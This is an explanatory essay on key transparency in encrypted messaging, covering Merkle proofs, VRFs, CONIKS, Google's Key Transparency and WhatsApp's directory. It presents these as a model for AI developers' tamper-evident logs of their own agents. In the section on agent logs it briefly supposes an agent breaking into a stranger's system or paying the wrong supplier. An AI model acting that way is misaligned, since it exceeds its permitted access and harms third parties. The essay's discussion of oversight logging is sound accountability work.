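# Company-run key directories as a model for AI developers' logs of their own agents

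## How a company can be checked on a list it keeps itself

Key transparency is a way for a messaging service to keep the list of its users' encryption keys so that users and outsiders can detect false entries. WhatsApp, Apple's iMessage and Signal all use some form of it. Each service writes and stores its own list, so the company being checked also keeps the record. AI developers that log their own agents' actions are in much the same position, and messaging services have worked on the problem for longer.

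The services need such a list for end-to-end encryption. Each user's device makes a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key, and sends the public key to the service. The service stores it in a key directory, which lists each user's public key. When Bob writes to Alice, his phone gets her public key from the directory and encrypts the message with it. Only Alice's private key can decrypt the message.

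The protection then depends on Bob getting the right key. Suppose the operator, or someone who has broken into its servers, makes a key pair and gives Bob the public key under Alice's name. Bob's phone then encrypts his message to the attacker, who reads it, perhaps changes it, encrypts it again with Alice's real key and sends it on. If Alice also gets a false key for Bob, the attacker can do the same with her replies. The encryption works as designed throughout, and neither phone shows anything wrong. Most services pass all messages through their own servers, and McMillion (2026) points out in *Key Transparency Architecture* that this makes the attack extremely easy for the operator.

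An operator may give out a false key without malicious intent. *DKVE* (2026) allows for this happening by mistake, and *One Protocol to Rule Them All?* (2023) for a provider swapping keys under legal compulsion. Transparency.dev's *Key Transparency offers tamper-evident key discovery* describes a proposal by officials of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that providers add "ghost" keys to a conversation without notifying its members. According to Fischer, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Encrypt It Really, Really Hardcore*, there is no public evidence that WhatsApp has ever attacked its users in this way. But without some check on the directory, users would have little chance of noticing if it had.

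### Comparing codes by hand

Messaging apps have long offered a remedy, which Signal calls the safety number and WhatsApp calls the security code. Each phone derives a long number from the keys it holds for the two sides of a chat, and the two users compare numbers in person or over another channel they trust. If someone has swapped a key, the numbers differ. This is an excellent check for two people who do it properly, because it doesn't rely on the operator's directory or an outside auditor.

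Few people complete the comparison properly. In *Is that you, Alice?*, Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017) asked 36 pairs of people to make it on WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger. When the researchers had warned them only of general threats, 14% on average found and completed the comparison. When the researchers also explained why it mattered, 79% did. The higher figure comes from people who had just been coached, and they still took about 11 minutes, which Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues call excessive in *Action Needed! Helping Users Find and Complete the Authentication Ceremony in Signal*.

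Better screens would help only to a degree. Fischer and colleagues list hurdles from earlier studies, including forgetfulness and social awkwardness. They also cite an argument that ordinary users are right not to bother, because the attack is rare but checking always takes effort. Each comparison covers only one pair of people and their current keys. If Alice sets up her account again, her key changes and all her contacts have to repeat the comparison.

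### A fingerprint for a whole list

Key transparency uses software to do the checking. Its designs derive from Certificate Transparency, an older public log of website certificates, and share a small set of tools.

A hash function turns any piece of data into a number of fixed length, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, any change to the input gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A Merkle tree extends this to a whole list. The company hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, called the root, remains.

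Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this toy version uses two-digit numbers. Alice's entry (her name together with her key) is 12, Bob's is 45, Carol's is 64 and Dan's is 38. To hash an entry, we multiply it by 7, add 3 and keep the last two digits, so Alice's 12 becomes 87. To hash a pair, we add 3 times the left number, 7 times the right number and 1, then keep the last two digits. Alice's 87 and Bob's 18 give 261 + 126 + 1 = 388, which becomes 88. Carol's 51 and Dan's 69 give 37 in the same way. Hashing 88 and 37 as a pair gives 264 + 259 + 1 = 524, so the root is 24.

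```
                24
             /      \
          88          37
         /  \        /  \
       87    18    51    69
     Alice  Bob  Carol  Dan
      (12)  (45)  (64)  (38)
```

Suppose Carol's phone has the root, 24, and has just received Bob's entry, 45. The phone can use an inclusion proof to check that this is the entry in the list, without having the whole list. It hashes 45 to get 18 and requests two numbers from the operator, Alice's hash (87) and the hash of the right-hand pair (37). It computes 88 from 87 and 18, then uses 88 and 37 to compute 24, which matches the root.

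If the operator replaces Bob's entry with a false one, say 52, every hash above it changes. The hash of 52 is 67, the hash of the left-hand pair becomes 31 and the root becomes 53. Anyone who kept the old root, 24, can see that the list has changed.

In the toy example, an operator can easily find a false number that passes the check. To pass off 52 under the old root, it could send Carol's phone 06 in place of Alice's 87, and the arithmetic would give 88 and then 24. Real hash functions are meant to prevent this. With SHA-256, whose output has 256 binary digits, nobody knows how to find such a number.

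Lists also grow, and an append-only proof (engineers also say "consistency proof") shows that the new list contains everything in the old one, unaltered. Suppose that yesterday's list had no Dan in it. Its root was 22, the hash of 88 and Carol's 51, and today's root is 24. The operator supplies 88, 51 and 69. The checker confirms that 88 and 51 give the old root, and that adding Dan's 69 gives the new one. If the operator had rewritten Bob's entry overnight, the left-hand pair would hash to 31, and no set of true hashes would give both roots.

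These proofs stay short because each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold. Two levels cover four entries, ten cover 1,024, and thirty cover 1,073,741,824. An inclusion proof takes one hash per level, so a proof for a billion entries needs about 30. At 32 bytes each, these hashes total less than a kilobyte, and a phone can check them with no noticeable delay.

The root is useful as a check only if the operator cannot disown it, so the operator signs it together with the number of entries. The result, called a tree head, is a short signed fingerprint that commits the operator to the whole list at one moment. Some systems publish their directory in numbered versions, called epochs, each with its own tree head. Someone other than the operator has to keep the old tree heads. Otherwise, as Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, the operator could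 alter a record and recompute the whole tree, and nobody would have an earlier tree head to compare with the new one.

### Finding a name, and hiding it

A tree that stores entries in order of arrival works well for append-only proofs but makes it hard to look people up, because Bob's phone cannot download a billion entries to find Alice. Key directories therefore add a prefix tree, in which an entry's search key, a string of binary digits, determines its place. A search starts at the top and turns left for a 0 and right for a 1. *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026) gives an example of a tree that holds the keys 00010, 00101, 10001, 10111 and 11011. A search for 01101 turns left and then finds no branch to the right, so the key is absent. The operator can prove this with hashes, just as it proves that an entry is present.

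Proof of absence lets a directory show that a key is current. If the directory numbers Alice's successive keys, the operator can prove that number 6 is there and number 7 is not, so Bob's phone can verify that it has the current key. A plain log cannot provide this proof. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, which adds a log to a small public key server, Valsorda acknowledges that the log's proofs show that a key is in the log but not that it is the latest.

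The prefix tree has the opposite weakness, because it offers no efficient way to prove that a new version still contains all the old data. McMillion and Linker's protocol, a draft internet standard, combines the two trees. Each time the prefix tree changes, its new root and the time are added as an entry in the arrival-order tree.

People who check the tree should not learn everyone's phone number, so the search key for each name (here, a phone number) is the output of a verifiable random function (VRF). Valsorda describes a VRF as a hash with a private and a public key. Only the operator can compute the output for a given name, but anyone who receives that output with its proof can confirm that it is the one correct output for that name. An ordinary hash would give little protection, because an attacker could hash every possible phone number on their own computer and look for matches.

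A commitment similarly hides the contents of an entry. The operator mixes the user's public key with some random bytes and hashes the result. The hash fixes the content without revealing it, and the operator gives the random bytes only to those entitled to see the content. When a user asks for erasure, the operator can destroy the random bytes along with the data. The hash stays in the log, but nobody can recover the content from it.

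### Three jobs

This mathematics doesn't stop an operator from lying, but it makes some lies detectable if somebody checks. The user's app refuses any key that arrives without an inclusion proof, so a false key is useless to an attacker unless it is in some version of the log. Three kinds of checker can then examine the log, and it is easy to confuse what each can do.

The log audit is a mechanical check on how the log grows. An outside organisation, the auditor, receives every change. In McMillion and Linker's procedure, the auditor checks that timestamps never run backwards, that each new entry was absent from the previous tree, and that each removed entry was present and had stayed long enough for its owner to have a chance to see it. It then recomputes the old root and compares it with its own record, computes the new root, and may sign it. This catches an operator that deletes an entry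 too early, rewrites one or backdates one. But an operator can still enter a false key for Alice without breaking these rules, because the auditor sees only VRF outputs and commitments. McMillion notes that the auditor cannot tell a new user from a changed key, or a real change from the dummy entries an operator may add to disguise its traffic. In *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, which explains Signal's system, Yen (2026) writes that auditors "can't verify the accuracy of the recorded data".

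Alice can detect a false key because her phone made the real one and can compare it with the key listed under her name. Regular checking of an entry by the person it concerns is called monitoring, and in a well-designed system her app does it in the background. It catches the false key that the auditor let through. Bob's phone should also check again later, because an attacker might insert a false key, wait for Bob to fetch it and then restore the real one. The second check would show that the key has changed, but not whether Alice got a new phone or an attacker replaced her key, so Bob still has to ask her.

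Monitoring catches a false key only if someone does it, and Valsorda compares an unmonitored log to backups that nobody ever restores. A user who stays offline too long, or whose device loses its record of earlier checks, can miss a key swap. Monitoring also does not help against a thief who has taken over Alice's whole account, because the directory then correctly lists the thief's key. Even when monitoring works, it finds the false key only after the directory has published it, and Bob may have sent many messages by then.

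It also assumes that Alice and Bob are looking at the same directory. An operator could keep two directories, showing Alice the one with her real key and Bob the other. Each would pass every check its reader made. Detecting this, which is called a split view, is a separate job from auditing and requires comparing what different people have received. McMillion lists three ways to do that. Users can compare tree heads directly, which works only if the comparisons eventually link all users. A phone can request the tree head a second time over an anonymous connection, so that the operator does not know which version to send. Or an outside party can sign tree heads and refuse to sign two different ones for the same moment, with every phone requiring that signature. The auditor often does this too, which is one reason people confuse the two jobs. A party that only stores or signs tree heads is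 called a witness. It needs far less data than an auditor, little more than the last tree head it saw and a proof that the new one extends it.

A user who finds a split holds signed tree heads that contradict each other and can publish them as evidence. If the operator shows everyone the same false key, there is no split to find, and Alice has to catch it by checking the key listed for her.

Signatures from outsiders are useful only if the outsiders are independent. When there are several, McMillion requires a majority to sign, because any two majorities share at least one member, who would have to sign both versions of the list. Valsorda's key server requires two signatures out of three, but one of the three witnesses belongs to Geomys, the organisation that runs the server. Geomys could in principle sign both versions itself and get one honest signature for each from the other two witnesses.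 This hardly matters for a demonstration, but it would if the company running the server had something to hide.

### Two things called auditing

Transparency.dev gives an auditor two roles: to confirm that the operator maintains the tree honestly, and to check the information inside it for good behaviour. The first is a log audit, which a program can do without understanding the entries and which ends in a yes or a no. The second is a content audit, in which people or programs examine what the entries say and whether they are true and complete. An accountant who checks a company's books against its bank statements is doing a content audit. This kind of audit requires access to readable entries, some outside evidence to compare them with, and usually judgement.

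In a key directory, the outside auditor checks only that the company has kept the list consistently, not that the entries are true. It couldn't check their truth, because VRF outputs and commitments hide their contents. The design can rely on users for that check, since each of them knows the correct value of one entry. An independent firm may therefore audit a company's log without anyone at the firm having read the entries.

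### When the entries are actions

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks by operating other software. A developer-run agent log would record the agent's tool calls (each command or request it issued, and what came back), the messages it sent and received, the payments it made, and the approvals it was given (which person or program allowed a step), with the time of each. The company that built the agent or runs its platform would keep this log on its own servers. If the agent has broken into a stranger's system or paid the wrong supplier, the log is evidence against the company that holds it. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach, addressed the general problem well before such agents existed. It assumes that nobody trusts the logger, and has auditors challenge the logger to prove that logged events are still there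 and that the log agrees with its earlier versions. An agent's counterparty, meaning the website, bank or customer its action affects, has the same reason to want such proof as Bob has when he asks a messaging service for Alice's key.

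## CONIKS and Google Key Transparency, the first designs

CONIKS was the first full design for key transparency in messaging. Melara, Blankstein and colleagues (2014) posted it as a preprint in December, and the finished paper, *CONIKS* (2015), appeared at USENIX Security the following August. According to the *Research* page on the project's website, the team had set out to build secure webmail that did not require users to trust the provider, and found that the underlying problem was the key directory.

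Certificate Transparency, the obvious model, suits websites better than people. To find a false certificate, a website's owner has to read the whole public log or have someone else do it. Melara and colleagues doubted that anyone would do this for ordinary users for free, and many messaging services don't want to publish their customer lists. CONIKS therefore stores keys in a prefix tree, hides each name's position with a simpler function related to the VRF, and lists commitments instead of the keys. Alice's phone can check her own entry with one short proof, which reveals almost nothing about anyone else's.

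The design lets Bob verify that he has the same entry for "alice" as everybody else, and relies on Alice's phone to detect whether that entry is wrong. It isn't meant to establish that the name "alice" belongs to a person called Alice.

### How CONIKS works

When Alice registers, her phone makes a key pair and sends the public key to the operator. The directory changes only once per epoch, which the researchers take to be about an hour. So that Alice can use her key sooner, the operator returns a signed promise to add it to the next version of the tree. Her phone checks in the next epoch that the key is there. If it isn't, she has the signed promise as evidence that the operator broke it.

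When Bob wants to write to Alice, his phone requests her key and uses an inclusion proof to check it against the current tree head, which CONIKS calls a signed tree root. If Alice has no account, the operator has to prove that instead.

Alice's phone looks up her own name in every epoch and alerts her only if it finds an unfamiliar key. She then has to decide whether the key came from an attack or from the tablet she set up that morning. The phone cannot skip epochs, or it might miss a false key that the operator listed for only an hour. A phone that has been off for two weeks has to check 336 hourly versions of the directory.

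Each tree head also contains a hash of the previous one, so the tree heads form a chain. The two-digit arithmetic used earlier for Merkle trees can show the effect. The chain starts from 50, and each new link is a hash of the old link and the new root (3 times the old link, plus 7 times the new root, plus 1, keeping the last two digits). In epoch 1 everyone sees the same list, whose root is 22. In epoch 2 the operator shows Bob the true list, with root 24, and shows Carol a list with a false key for Bob, with root 53. In epoch 3 it restores Bob's real key in Carol's list and shows both of them root 24.

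| Epoch | Root shown to Bob | Bob's link | Root shown to Carol | Carol's link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 05 | 22 | 05 |
| 2 | 24 | 84 | 53 | 87 |
| 3 | 24 | 21 | 24 | 30 |

By epoch 3 Bob and Carol have identical directories but different chains. The operator has to maintain both chains indefinitely. If it ever sends Carol's phone a tree head from Bob's chain, the phone detects that the new tree head doesn't link to the one it has stored.

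Still, neither of them can detect the split without comparing tree heads with someone else. Melara and colleagues relied mainly on the messaging and email services to make this comparison possible. At the start of every epoch, each service sends its new tree head to the others, which check its signature and its link to the previous tree head, then keep the latest one. This takes less than 1 kB of storage per service, so one machine can follow thousands of them. Bob's phone picks one or more of these services at random, requests the tree head they hold for his own service, and compares it with the one he was given directly. Melara and colleagues call the services auditors in this role, but in the terms used above they are witnesses. They don't examine the changes inside the tree, so Alice's phone has to check every epoch itself.

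### What the checks cost

The bandwidth estimates assume a service with 2^32 users, about 4.3 billion, of whom up to 1% add or change a key each day. With hourly epochs, that is about two million changes per epoch. A path through the tree is about 32 hashes long, but Alice's phone needs only the hashes on her path that have changed since the last epoch. Two million scattered changes alter about the top 21 levels of the tree, so at 32 bytes per hash, plus 64 bytes for the signature, the phone downloads 736 bytes per epoch, or about 17.7 kB a day. (The paper gives 17.6 kB in one place and 19.1 kB in another.) Doubling the number of users and changes would add only one hash per epoch.

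Looking up another person's key uses about 1.2 kB of data. Following a service's tree heads uses 104 bytes per epoch, or 2.5 kB a day, however many users the service has.

The team also built a server and tested it on one ordinary machine, with 64 GB of memory set aside for it. With 10 million users in the tree, the server took 2.6 seconds to apply 1,000 changes. Melara and colleagues describe 1,000 as roughly three times what an epoch would bring, but at their assumed rate of 1% a day, 10 million users would make about 4,200 changes an hour. Even if the time grew in proportion, the server would need only about 11 seconds in each hour, so the error doesn't affect their conclusion. A more serious limit is that the prototype, which combined a chat plug-in with this server, did not support key changes, the issue that later worried messaging companies most.

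### The odds of catching a split view

Suppose the operator shows Alice version A of the directory, with her real key, and shows Bob version B, with a false key for her. It sends A to half of the other services and B to the other half. If Alice's phone queries one service at random, there is a 1 in 2 chance that it gets version A again and she learns nothing. Bob has the same chance of getting version B again, so both miss the split with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If each makes five queries, that probability falls to (1/4)^5, or 1 in 1,024, so at least one of them finds the split 99.9% of the time.

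An even division is the operator's best choice. If the operator instead sent version A to 90% of the services, Alice would miss the split with probability 0.9^5, or 59%, but Bob would miss it with probability 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. The chance of both missing it would be about 6 in a million.

A share *p* of the services might collude with the operator and give each user the version that user already has. A query then fails if it reaches a colluding service or an honest one that happens to hold the same version as the user. If the honest services are split evenly between the two versions, the probability of failure is *p* + (1 − *p*)/2 = (1 + *p*)/2. Two users who make five queries each make ten in all.

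| Share of services colluding | Chance that Alice or Bob finds the split |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| 10% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 40% |
| All | 0% |

The estimate is a number of queries, and the time they take depends on how often the app sends them. An app that sent all five at once could find the split within the epoch, while one that sent a single query per hourly epoch would take five hours. The estimate also assumes that there are many services to choose from and that the operator cannot predict the choice. If there is only one auditor, the two users are certain to find the split when the auditor is honest and both consult it, and they will never find it if the auditor colludes with the operator.

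### Losing a phone

Cross-checking doesn't protect Alice against a false key that the operator shows to everyone. Her protection then depends on who may change her key, and CONIKS lets her choose between two policies for this.

Under the strict policy, other people's phones accept a new key for Alice only if her old key has signed the change. The operator doesn't have her old private key, so it cannot replace her key without their phones detecting it. But if Alice loses her only phone, she cannot sign a change either, and her username is lost for good. Anyone who later recovers the phone and its key could take over the abandoned name. Melara and colleagues suggest letting the operator mark such a name as permanently closed, which requires little extra trust because the operator could cut the account off anyway.

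Under the default policy, the operator also accepts unsigned changes, for example after Alice enters her password on a new phone. Melara and colleagues consider this essential for most people, who cannot look after a private key for life. But it also lets the operator replace Alice's key and claim that she asked for the change. Her phone will detect the new key, but only Alice knows that she didn't request it, and nothing in the log would prove this.

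The same choice comes up when someone adds a second device. The default policy requires only a password, while the strict policy requires an existing device to approve the new one. Users have found pairing devices awkward and easy to get wrong.

### Evidence after the fact

A user who has caught a split view has strong evidence, because anyone with the operator's public key can verify the two contradictory tree heads. Melara and colleagues propose that the app warn its user and send both tree heads to every auditor it can reach. The app could also attach them to messages, and users could post them on social media. Melara and colleagues leave the details to future work. All of this requires a network connection that the operator doesn't control.

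A false key leaves weaker evidence under the default policy. Alice can prove that the operator listed the key, but not that she never asked for it. If many people complained publicly at once, they would probably be believed, but a single complaint looks much like a mistake by a user who forgot adding a key for an old tablet.

In both cases the evidence comes after the attack. Unless Alice has chosen the strict policy, Bob's phone accepts any key that has a valid proof under the current tree head. Up to an hour can pass before Alice's phone next checks her entry. The design therefore works mainly as a deterrent. Melara and colleagues assume that the operator has a reputation to protect, and concede that CONIKS cannot stop one that is willing to attack its users openly. They also suggest that the log might help a company resist a government order to insert a false key, because complying would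 create public evidence and damage the company's reputation, though they note that legal experts disagree about this.

### Why messaging companies held back

From November 2014 to October 2015, the CONIKS team discussed the design with engineers at Google, Yahoo, Apple and Open Whisper Systems, Signal's developer at the time. The USENIX paper stated that several major providers were building key servers based on CONIKS. By March 2016 Melara was less hopeful. Melara listed five barriers, none of them related to bandwidth or computing power, in *Why Making Johnny's Key Management Transparent is So Challenging* (2016), an essay for Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. Melara had no firm information on when anyone would deploy the system.

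The services had little reason to audit each other. Email providers exchange messages and could agree to exchange tree heads too, once they had a common format. iMessage and Signal are closed systems that don't interoperate with anyone, so each would have to find outside auditors that both it and its users would trust. This undermines the 99.9% estimate, which depends on a large pool of independent services to query. An AI developer that keeps a log of its own agents is in a similar position, since it has no natural partners to exchange tree heads with.

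The engineers also worried about blame. The operator signs everything it publishes, so an inconsistency always points to the operator, whether the cause was a hacker, a software fault or a dishonest employee. The engineers feared that users would then leave, perhaps for a service with no key transparency at all. This objection is weak from the user's point of view, because the user's messages are at risk whatever the cause. But it shows why a company might hesitate, since keeping a log exposes it to embarrassment that competitors without one avoid.

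Account recovery was a third difficulty. An early version of CONIKS allowed only signed key changes. The engineers asked for something easier to use, so the team made unsigned changes the default. The engineers then saw the lack of evidence about who had made a change as one of the main barriers to deployment. They wanted a recovery method that would leave no doubt about who had started it, but nobody had one. Some of the companies also considered even a brief window for attack too long.

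Melara called the warnings to users the biggest challenge. The cost estimates assume a service with a billion users, 1% of whom change keys each day. That makes 10 million changes a day, almost all from new phones and reinstalled apps. A fake recovery by the operator produces the same record as a real one, so the app cannot tell them apart. Even a warning about inconsistent tree heads might only mean that the phone's and server's clocks disagree. People who see many false warnings stop reading them, so an operator could get away with an attack that the system had detected.

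### Google's log-backed map

Google had been working on a similar system before CONIKS appeared. In August 2014, *Google End-to-End plans on using key directories with a CT-like verification protocol* (Vela Nava, 2014) described a planned key directory for End-to-End, the company's email encryption project. Each entry would point to the user's previous one, so that she could list all her past keys without downloading the whole log.

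Google released Key Transparency on 12 January 2017. *Security Through Transparency* (Hurst and Belvin, 2017) called it "an open-source prototype". Hurst and Belvin wanted a general directory that any app developer could use. Key Transparency kept CONIKS's prefix tree, its hidden positions and commitments, and its principle that users check their own entries. It replaced CONIKS's chain of tree heads with the append-only log from Certificate Transparency.

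The reason for this replacement was speed. With a chain, a phone has to download every link. *Key Transparency Contributions*, a design note from the project, explains that a log allows far shorter proofs. Google's test server could publish a new version as often as once a second, or 86,400 tree heads a day. If each were 104 bytes, as in CONIKS, a phone would have to download about 9 MB a day to follow them. An append-only proof needs about 25 hashes, less than a kilobyte, even after a year of such updates.

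*Verifiable Data Structures* (2015), by the Google engineers Eijdenberg, Laurie and Cutter, describes a log-backed map, which combines a map with two logs. The map is a table, stored in a prefix tree, that gives the current value for each name. One log records every operation, and the operator computes the map by applying the operations in order. The other log stores the root of each version of the map.

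In the earlier toy directory, the operations would be "set Alice to 12", "set Bob to 45", "set Carol to 64" and "set Dan to 38". Anyone who applies these four operations gets a map with root 24. If the operator changes Bob's key to 52 in the map without logging an operation, the root becomes 53. Users' phones would accept proofs under that root, but an auditor who replayed the log would get 24 and know that something was wrong. If the operator does log "set Bob to 52", the replay matches the map, but the false entry stays in the log permanently, where Bob's phone can find it.

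The phone therefore gets a short proof of the current value, while outside checkers, which Google called monitors, have to replay everything. In Google's architecture document for the project, a user's phone signs each change it requests and includes a hash of the previous change to that account. The server applies the changes in batches and may use the new map only once the log has accepted its root. Monitors then verify that an authorised key signed each change and that no change is missing from the account's chain. They also sign and publish the log roots they have seen, so that others can look for a split view. Like the log auditors described earlier, a monitor cannot tell whose key is changing.

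The links between changes also help a phone that has been offline. If monitors have verified that no change is missing, the phone can read only the changes to its own account and skip the versions in which its account did not change. In *Another Take At Public Key Distribution*, Perrin (2015), a co-designer of Signal's encryption protocol, had discussed a similar idea from Andres Erbsen of MIT. He thought monitors could manage the computing, since a directory with a million changes a day would give each one only about ten updates a second, but he saw "big questions about who would run them".

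Google had no clear answer to that. Hurst and Belvin hoped for an "ecosystem of mutually auditing directories". This was the original CONIKS plan, which closed services had already found unworkable. Eijdenberg and colleagues expected a small number of dedicated auditors to do full replays. Transparency.dev's description of Key Transparency does not define the network through which users' apps would compare roots. The 2017 announcement named no outside organisation that had agreed to act as a monitor.

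Google went further than CONIKS on account recovery. Google's *Key Transparency* (2020), the project's published instructions, explains that every change needs a signature from a key on the account's list of authorised keys. The log then shows whether the user, the provider or a separate recovery service made the change. If the provider resets Alice's key, it has to sign the change itself and cannot pretend that her phone did it, though it can still claim that she asked for the reset.

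### A case for blockchains

In February 2017 okTurtles, a group that favoured blockchains, published a comparison of these systems. The group judged that CONIKS could detect and prevent attacks if several conditions held. It said Google's version could only sometimes detect them, because Google's server managed users' keys and an app therefore couldn't tell an attack from an ordinary change of device. It rated blockchain directories above both on most counts.

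The contrast between CONIKS and Google's system is too sharp, because CONIKS has the same difficulty with unsigned changes under its default policy. okTurtles disregarded this difficulty by assuming that the app never lets the server reset a key. That amounts to assuming the strict policy, under which users can be locked out permanently. Google's later instructions describe a record of who signed each change, which CONIKS lacks under its default policy. An account whose list contained only the user's own keys would get much the same protection as under the strict policy, with the same risk of a lockout.

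okTurtles also wrote that prevention in CONIKS depended on new cryptography that few people had verified. The cryptography in question computes the hidden positions of names, and prevention doesn't come from there. It comes from the ordinary signatures that the strict policy requires. But okTurtles had reason to worry about it. Positions have to be unique as well as hidden. An operator that could prove two positions for "alice" could list her real key at one, where her phone would check it, and a false key at the other for Bob. Both entries would sit under the same root, so no comparison of tree heads would reveal the attack. The formula in the USENIX paper allowed this, because it left the position's secret ingredient out of the hash that was supposed to fix it. In April 2017 Melara and colleagues corrected the scheme in their preprint. They had copied the error from an earlier paper, and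 they credited Sharon Goldberg and Leonid Reyzin with finding it.

A public blockchain makes a split view difficult because many independent computers keep the same list, but it does not establish that a key belongs to Alice, and it cannot help her when she loses her phone. okTurtles acknowledged that its preferred system still needed a method of key recovery and that users would need cryptocurrency to update their entries. A phone that doesn't store the blockchain also has to get its contents from someone else's server. okTurtles proposed, among other safeguards, querying two independent servers chosen at random, which relies on honest outsiders, as the cross-checking in CONIKS does. In 2016 Bonneau, one of the CONIKS researchers, proposed EthIKS, in which a service keeps its own directory and uses a blockchain only to check it.

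It is harder to dismiss okTurtles's condition that no single company controls both the server and all the apps that check it. WhatsApp, Apple and Signal each write the app and run the directory. CONIKS assumes that the app is trustworthy, so an operator could release one that skips the checks.

### What became of Google's project

E2EMail, a browser extension for encrypted email that grew out of End-to-End, was the obvious first user. Six weeks after the announcement, Google's *E2EMail research project has left the nest* (2017) described it as a community project and no longer a Google product. E2EMail was using a bare-bones key server for testing, and Google called Key Transparency crucial to its further development. Hurst, still at Google, later wrote in Unmitigated Risk's *Secure, Privacy Preserving Key Discovery for End-To-End Encryption* that nobody had yet solved the problem at WhatsApp's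 scale, and described Google's own system as unfinished.

Eijdenberg and colleagues had stated that phones could efficiently detect a split view of a map, but transparency.dev's *Verifying Evolution of Logs vs Maps* later corrected this. A map, like any prefix tree, has no short append-only proof. Even if a map only ever gains entries, the proof needs several hashes for each new one. For two million additions to a directory of the size assumed for CONIKS, the proof would be about 2 GB, too much for a phone to download every hour. So either every user has to check their own entry in every version, or outside verifiers have to process all the changes. The log made it possible to publish new versions quickly, but both kinds of work grow with the number of versions. By the CONIKS formula, a phone that checked its own entry once a second would download about 30 MB a day, compared with 17.7 kB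 for hourly checks.

Key Transparency ran on Trillian, Google's software for logs and maps. Trillian's *Experimental Beam Map Generation* (2026) says the developers deleted the original map, which they could update continuously, partly because frequent versions could leave users with so much to verify that nobody would do it. It had also become slow at large sizes. The replacement builds the whole map in batches and has processed about a billion entries in under 25 minutes. This brings the map's updates back to roughly the frequency of CONIKS's hourly epochs.

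Google last changed the Key Transparency code on 5 July 2021, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, and has since archived the project. The final instructions still describe it as a work in progress and direct readers to a test server that accepted made-up logins. Nothing in these records or in Google's statements suggests that it ever ran for a large service. Fischer and colleagues describe WhatsApp as the first popular chat app to introduce key transparency on a large scale. WhatsApp did so in 2023, building on two later research designs, SEEMless and Parakeet. In *Auditing Key Transparency*, Galicer, Meunier and Lewi also date the launches by iMessage and the email service Proton to that year.

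## WhatsApp's auditable key directory and its auditor, Cloudflare

Meta, which owns WhatsApp, announced the app's auditable key directory (AKD) in April 2023. WhatsApp's users register or replace tens of thousands of keys a minute, according to Meta (2023), and nobody can keep up with that by comparing security codes. A group of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs, each with its own code, and one member's new phone changes 99 of them. Meta published the program code so that outsiders can verify the directory's proofs themselves.

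### One key change

Suppose Alice installs WhatsApp on a new phone. According to WhatsApp's technical paper *Key Transparency Overview* (August 2023), her phone makes a key pair and uploads the public key. The server stores the key under her phone number and puts a copy in a publish queue.

Every five minutes, a program called the sequencer moves everything in the queue into the tree, which creates a new epoch. Only one program may write to the tree, because each version builds on the one before. Batching saves computation because thousands of changes share the same upper branches, which the sequencer recomputes only once per batch. If Alice's new key is her sixth, it gets its own place in the tree and doesn't overwrite the fifth. A VRF computes that place from her phone number, the key's version number and a flag that marks the key as current or old.

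The sequencer then produces an append-only proof, which WhatsApp also calls an audit proof, and uploads it to public storage at Amazon. A setting there prevents anyone from changing or deleting the file for at least five years. Finally, the sequencer signs the new root.

Bob's phone can use Alice's new key before any of this has happened. The phone checks the key against the directory only when Bob opens her contact page or the encryption page for their chat. It then sends the server Alice's number and the key it holds for her, along with Bob's own number and key. If Alice's key is still in the queue, the server replies that it is pending. Otherwise it sends an inclusion proof. The phone recomputes the root, confirms that the proof contains the key it has been using, and verifies WhatsApp's signature on the root with a public key built into the app. It checks Bob's own key too. If a check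 fails, the app suggests comparing codes by hand.

In the general design, an app refuses any key that arrives without a proof. WhatsApp's app, as the 2023 paper describes it, uses the key first and checks it later, only if the user opens the page that runs the check. This protects people much better against mass interception than against an attack on one chosen person. Suppose somebody opens that page in 1% of the conversations under attack while the false key is in place. An attack on one conversation would go unnoticed 99% of the time, but an attack on 500 conversations would go entirely unnoticed only 0.7% of the time (0.99^500).

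### Checking a history, not every epoch

CONIKS required a phone to check every epoch. With five-minute epochs, a phone that had been offline for two weeks would have to make 4,032 checks. *SEEMless* (Chase, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019) removed this requirement, and WhatsApp's directory follows its design.

When Alice moves from key 5 to key 6, a SEEMless operator adds two entries to its tree, "Alice, key 6", which holds the new key, and "Alice, key 5, stale", which is empty. Bob's phone accepts key 6 as current if the tree contains "Alice, key 6" and doesn't contain "Alice, key 6, stale". The operator never removes either kind of entry, so Alice's phone can be offline for weeks and then request the history of her keys.

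*Parakeet* (Malvai, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2023) sets out what the phone has to check in that history. Each key must have gone stale in the same epoch that its successor appeared, and no key above number 6 may exist. The phone can't test every higher number, so it tests 7 and then only the powers of two (8, 16, 32 and so on) up to the latest epoch number. This is enough because a proof for key 11, for example, also has to show that key 8 exists. At epoch 489,193, which WhatsApp reached in September 2024, Alice's phone would need 17 proofs of absence, however long it had been off.

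Epochs can be short because phones don't have to check every one. In Chase and colleagues' tests, key changes took effect in less than a minute, compared with the hour that CONIKS assumed. But auditors have more to do, because Alice can find a false key in her history only if the operator hasn't since deleted it, so somebody has to check every epoch for deletions. SEEMless and Parakeet need at least one honest auditor to examine each update in full, whereas CONIKS needed outsiders only to compare tree heads.

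SEEMless stored too much data to serve billions of users. Each new key changes every hash above it in the tree, and SEEMless kept the old hashes as well as the new ones. Malvai and colleagues, three of whom worked at Meta, wrote the epoch number into each entry so that the operator could store only the current tree's hashes.

| | SEEMless | Parakeet |
|---|---|---|
| Storage after one year, with an epoch every 10 minutes | 21.4 TB | 0.87 TB |
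| Time to add 100,000 users | 66 minutes (to 300,000 existing users) | 19 minutes (to 500,000) |
| Separate trips to the database | 47 | 1 or 2 |

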